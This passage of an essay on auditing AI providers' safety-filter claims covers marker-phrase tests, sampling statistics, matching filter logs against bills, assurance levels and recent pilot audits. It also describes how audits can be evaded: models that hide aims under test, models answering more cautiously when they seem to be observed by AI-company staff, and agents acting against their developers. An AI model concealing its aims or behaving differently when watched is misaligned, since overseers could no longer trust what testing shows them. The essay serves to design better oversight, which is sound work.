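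If the phrase doesn't come back, the filter may have blocked it, or the model may not have repeated it. To tell which, the auditor needs to send the same prompt to a test copy without the filter and confirm that the phrase comes back. Datadog took a similar precaution with Copilot Studio by checking that the log was recording other events.

The tests should vary whatever might affect the filter, such as the language, the length of the answer and the time of day. Testing with the marker phrase does not measure how well the filter recognises real harm, so that needs a separate test with harmful examples.

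### How many tests are enough

If a share *p* of requests escapes the filter and the auditor tests *n* requests at random, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. One failure in those 3,000 tests would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

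If a platform handles a million requests a month and 0.1% of them bypass the filter, it still returns 1,000 unfiltered answers a month. No realistic number of tests can prove that the filter checked every request.

The limit also applies only to the population that the auditor sampled. An auditor who sends 3,000 prompts from one new account has learned about that account, and customers with exemptions have different settings. Choosing accounts at random helps less than one might expect:

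| Share of accounts that are exempt | Chance that 300 random accounts include none of them | Accounts needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 55% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |

The middle row matches the earlier example, in which 200 of 100,000 accounts were exempt but sent about 17% of the requests. A sample of 300 accounts would more often than not include none of the exempt accounts, whereas a sample of 300 requests from the provider's records would include about 50 that those accounts sent.

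Even that is too few to show much about how the system treats exempt customers, and a smaller group might contribute two or three requests or none. The auditor should therefore use the register to sample each exempt group and report its result separately. A combined figure can be too high for one group and too low for another. For example, if the filter checks all ordinary requests and no exempt ones, the combined figure might be 83%, although the actual rates are 100% and 0%.

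When testing an exempt account, the auditor expects the marker phrase to get through and checks whether the exemption is wider than the provider approved. For example, a customer with permission to switch off the violence filter should still have the self-harm filter.

The timing of the tests also matters. If the filter stopped for one hour in March, 300 tests at random times during the month would miss the outage about 67% of the time, and 3,000 would miss it about 2% of the time. If the auditor ran all 3,000 tests on one afternoon, they would almost certainly miss the outage.

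### Matching the filter's log against the bills

Records can cover every request, which tests cannot. The auditor takes a count of answers from a system that does not depend on the filter, such as billing, and looks for a filter decision to match each one. The result for March might look like this:

| Answers in March | Number |
|---|---|
| Billed to customers | 1,000,000 |
| Matched to a filter decision | 962,000 |
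| Unmatched, from accounts with an approved exemption | 30,000 |
| Unmatched, during a recorded filter outage | 7,200 |
| Unmatched, with no explanation | 800 |

The provider's claim was false for 3.8% of answers, most of which the provider could have explained in advance. The auditor should first investigate the 800 unexplained answers, which may come from a software fault, an unlisted route or an undocumented exception. A random sample of 3,000 answers would contain only two or three of them, too few to reveal a pattern, but the full list might show that all 800 came from one account or one night.

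The auditor has to match individual requests, because totals can agree by accident. If the filter logs 5,000 answers twice and skips another 5,000, its total will still equal the number of answers sent. The auditor can match requests by their identifiers and times, without reading customers' prompts.

The two records must also be independent. If billing and the filter log both draw on the same gateway, a request that bypasses the gateway will appear in neither. Free use by the provider's own staff won't appear in the bills. Large customers could supply a third record by sending the auditor their own request counts. On Azure, they could include the number of responses that carried the error message for a failed filter check.

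An auditor could also check how much work the machines running the model have done. Brundage and colleagues recommend *compute accounting*, which tracks a company's computing power to check that the company used it as described. They intend it for detecting large undisclosed training runs and deployments, and warn that it is technically difficult. It could expose a busy second endpoint, but it would be unlikely to reveal 800 missing requests in a million because answers vary so much in length.

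### When a finding expires

Next, the auditor should review every outage during the period and every change to the filter, its thresholds and the routes. The dates of these events help explain unmatched answers and show whether tests from early March still apply to the system running at the end of the month.

A provider can change a model's behaviour without altering the model itself, by relaxing a filter threshold, replacing a classifier, or sending some users' requests elsewhere at certain times of day. Brundage and colleagues call this *configuration drift*. They want automated monitoring of such settings, reviews after major releases or incidents, and, once or twice a year, a deeper examination of slow-moving matters such as governance. An audit's conclusion should list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them changes.

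For the filter claim, those conditions could include the model version, the filter's version and thresholds, the list of routes and the share of requests that are exempt. The auditor might also have the finding expire after, say, 90 days in case a change goes unnoticed. But if every small update cancelled the finding, customers would never have a valid one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on which changes are large enough to matter.

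An audit finding about March still holds in April, but it is no longer good evidence about the current system. But if someone discovers that the records were incomplete, as happened with Copilot's audit log, the auditor has to withdraw the finding about March. Providers should therefore be obliged to report such discoveries to past auditors.

### AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who follows all these steps still relies on the company for much of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to show readers how much an auditor has taken on trust. Brundage heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026 that assume investment in the necessary methods.

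| Level | Typical access | What the auditor still has to trust | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of a system, with its safety classifiers on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Some model internals, samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
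| AAL-3 | All models, detailed logs and continuous monitoring, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has an evasion method unknown to experts | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

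Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The negative tests could fit into an AAL-1 audit. The register, logs and interviews require roughly AAL-2 access, and matching every request requires more than the log samples typical of that level. But Brundage and colleagues say that an AAL-2 audit cannot detect hidden "shadow" systems, which only the top two levels are meant to catch. An honest auditor at AAL-2 would therefore report only that the filter covered the routes the auditor knew about.

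### Audits since January 2026

From mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR, an outside reviewer that later investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk of AI agents inside these companies acting against their developers' wishes, but not whether customers' requests went through a filter.

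In August, Google let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing them the model's weights or seeing their questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tests, which ran inside protected hardware. AVERI used unpublished questions from a standard safety test, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content.

According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services signed and verified the hardware's attestation. Google received a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot is evidence that an auditor can keep test questions secret from a developer. It tested a model in a sealed machine, so it could not show what the filters on Google's live service had done.

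METR's investigation at OpenAI was closer to an audit of past events, but under tight limits. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that METR's three researchers had seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. An auditor of the filter claim would have trouble under similar terms, because in step 2 the auditor must be free to look for routes the company did not mention.

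More audits should follow under the White House accord, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments set no date for the auditors to finish.

### The audit gap

Some laws may call for evidence that no auditor can currently provide. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) defines the *audit gap* as the difference between the access implied by the evidence a law accepts and the access independent evaluators can get. The paper measures both on a five-step scale, in ascending order: observing a model's answers, access to documents, partial access to internals, full access to internals, and verification by a state.

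They coded 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary codes and company frameworks. For each, they identified what evidence developers are expected to produce, what would have to be true of the model for that evidence to mean anything, and what access an evaluator would need to check it. For the evaluators' side of the comparison, they used the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025 between AI companies and four organisations, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute.

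A green rating means that evaluators can routinely check the claims, amber means that they could partly check them under special access arrangements, and red means that the access does not exist at scale. No instrument was green throughout. Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests for specific properties such as bias and robustness, came closest, with a mix of green and amber. California's SB 53 was red.

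The coding has serious limits, some of which Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text and used secondary sources for the rest. Deciding what evaluators should be able to obtain is also partly a value judgement. They recoded five disputed instruments and report that 17 of the 21 would still have a gap for at least one type of claim.

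That check does not address the judgement involved in assigning the colours. SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act have the same access code, but one is red and the other amber, so the difference must come from a judgement about what each law implicitly demands. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks, and Seth and Sankarapu infer that this presumes proof that a model has no hidden objectives. A reader who considers the law a disclosure requirement could reasonably give it another colour. The study is therefore stronger evidence that some safety claims are hard to verify than that a particular law requires the impossible.

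### What no test of behaviour can establish

The argument for the audit gap is stronger than the coding. A model that hides an aim whenever someone tests it gives the same test answers as a model that never had the aim, so more tests of the same kind do not help distinguish them.

An auditor can check a claim that a filter ran, because the filter is a separate program that leaves a record the auditor can match with a bill. The auditor can also test a claim about how often the filter catches harm, but only for a stated set of examples, since attackers may write prompts that the set does not contain. One successful test is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability. Failing to find the ability is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because a more skilled tester might succeed.

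Access to a model's internals may help evaluators detect hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes of a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate. They propose that evaluators reproduce a developer's probe results inside protected hardware, along with two other kinds of internal evidence. They concede that a developer could train a model to pass these checks too. Goyal and colleagues also found that more access to a model's internals did not always improve their lie detectors' results on kinds of lies absent from the detectors' training.

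An auditor can report that the filter returned a verdict on 96.2% of the model's answers in March, but should not claim on that basis that the model is safe.

### When the company recognises the test

A provider that recognises an auditor's account could send the auditor's requests through a stricter filter, so the auditor should buy some access as an ordinary customer, under names and payment details the provider does not know. The prompts should also resemble normal use, which is difficult when the test relies on a marker phrase. The provider has to program the filter to block the phrase, so it could also program the system to switch the filter on only when the phrase appears. The auditor can reduce this risk by mixing in harmful examples the provider has never seen, and by checking the filter log to see whether the test requests were handled like the requests around them.

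Models may also behave differently with testers. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. A cautious model produces less text for an output filter to block, so the test might never trigger the filter.

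Goyal and colleagues simulated a more direct form of cheating, in which a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Detecting this depended on access to the model's internal calculations. The experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to large language models. It does suggest that sending more prompts does little to help an auditor who cannot trust the answers.

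Chiodo favours sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling random interactions does not help anyone anticipate new problems. His objection is fair when samples are used to forecast risk, but it matters less for the filter claim, which is about what happened in March. A provider cannot easily alter the record of how it treated a million past requests once the auditor has copies of the bills and the filter log.

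### Confidentiality, privacy and cost

A list of routes and exempt accounts would be valuable to an attacker, so a provider has good reason to keep it on its premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors examine such material there under strict confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with Anthropic free to redact sensitive or proprietary information but not findings it merely dislikes. Critics told Krywko that such redactions would be commercial decisions, and that auditors who share an office and social life with employees may find it hard to criticise them. The provider should not be able to redact the totals, and an agreement made before the audit could guarantee publication of the number of requests, the exempt share and the unexplained remainder.

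An auditor can match records without reading customers' text, which limits the privacy problem. Negative tests of exempt accounts are harder. A law firm that has stopped the provider's staff from reading its prompts won't want an auditor in its account. The auditor could instead create an account with identical settings and send made-up prompts through it. This would miss a fault specific to the firm's account, but the auditor might still find that fault by matching the firm's bills with the filter log.

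Nobody appears to have published a price for testing a single claim like this one. Checking one filter should take less work than an AAL-2 audit of a whole company, and once the provider has built software to match its records, the provider could run it every day. The auditor would then check the matching software and a sample of the matches. MINT Research reports that legal agreements and code review were the main expense in Google's pilot, and that the protected hardware added less than 5% to computing costs. Standard contracts may therefore save more money than faster tests.

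It also matters who pays the auditor. AVERI took no payment for the Google pilot and refuses cash from leading AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models. Its head, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that companies pay for an audit but do not choose the auditor.

Regulators can start without a full audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as relying on companies to manage risks and on government bodies to verify what they say. It concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation for this. An authority that can demand documents but not inspect systems could ask a provider for its exact claim, its list of routes and a signed version of the table of matched and unmatched answers. It could then buy access to the model and run the negative tests itself.
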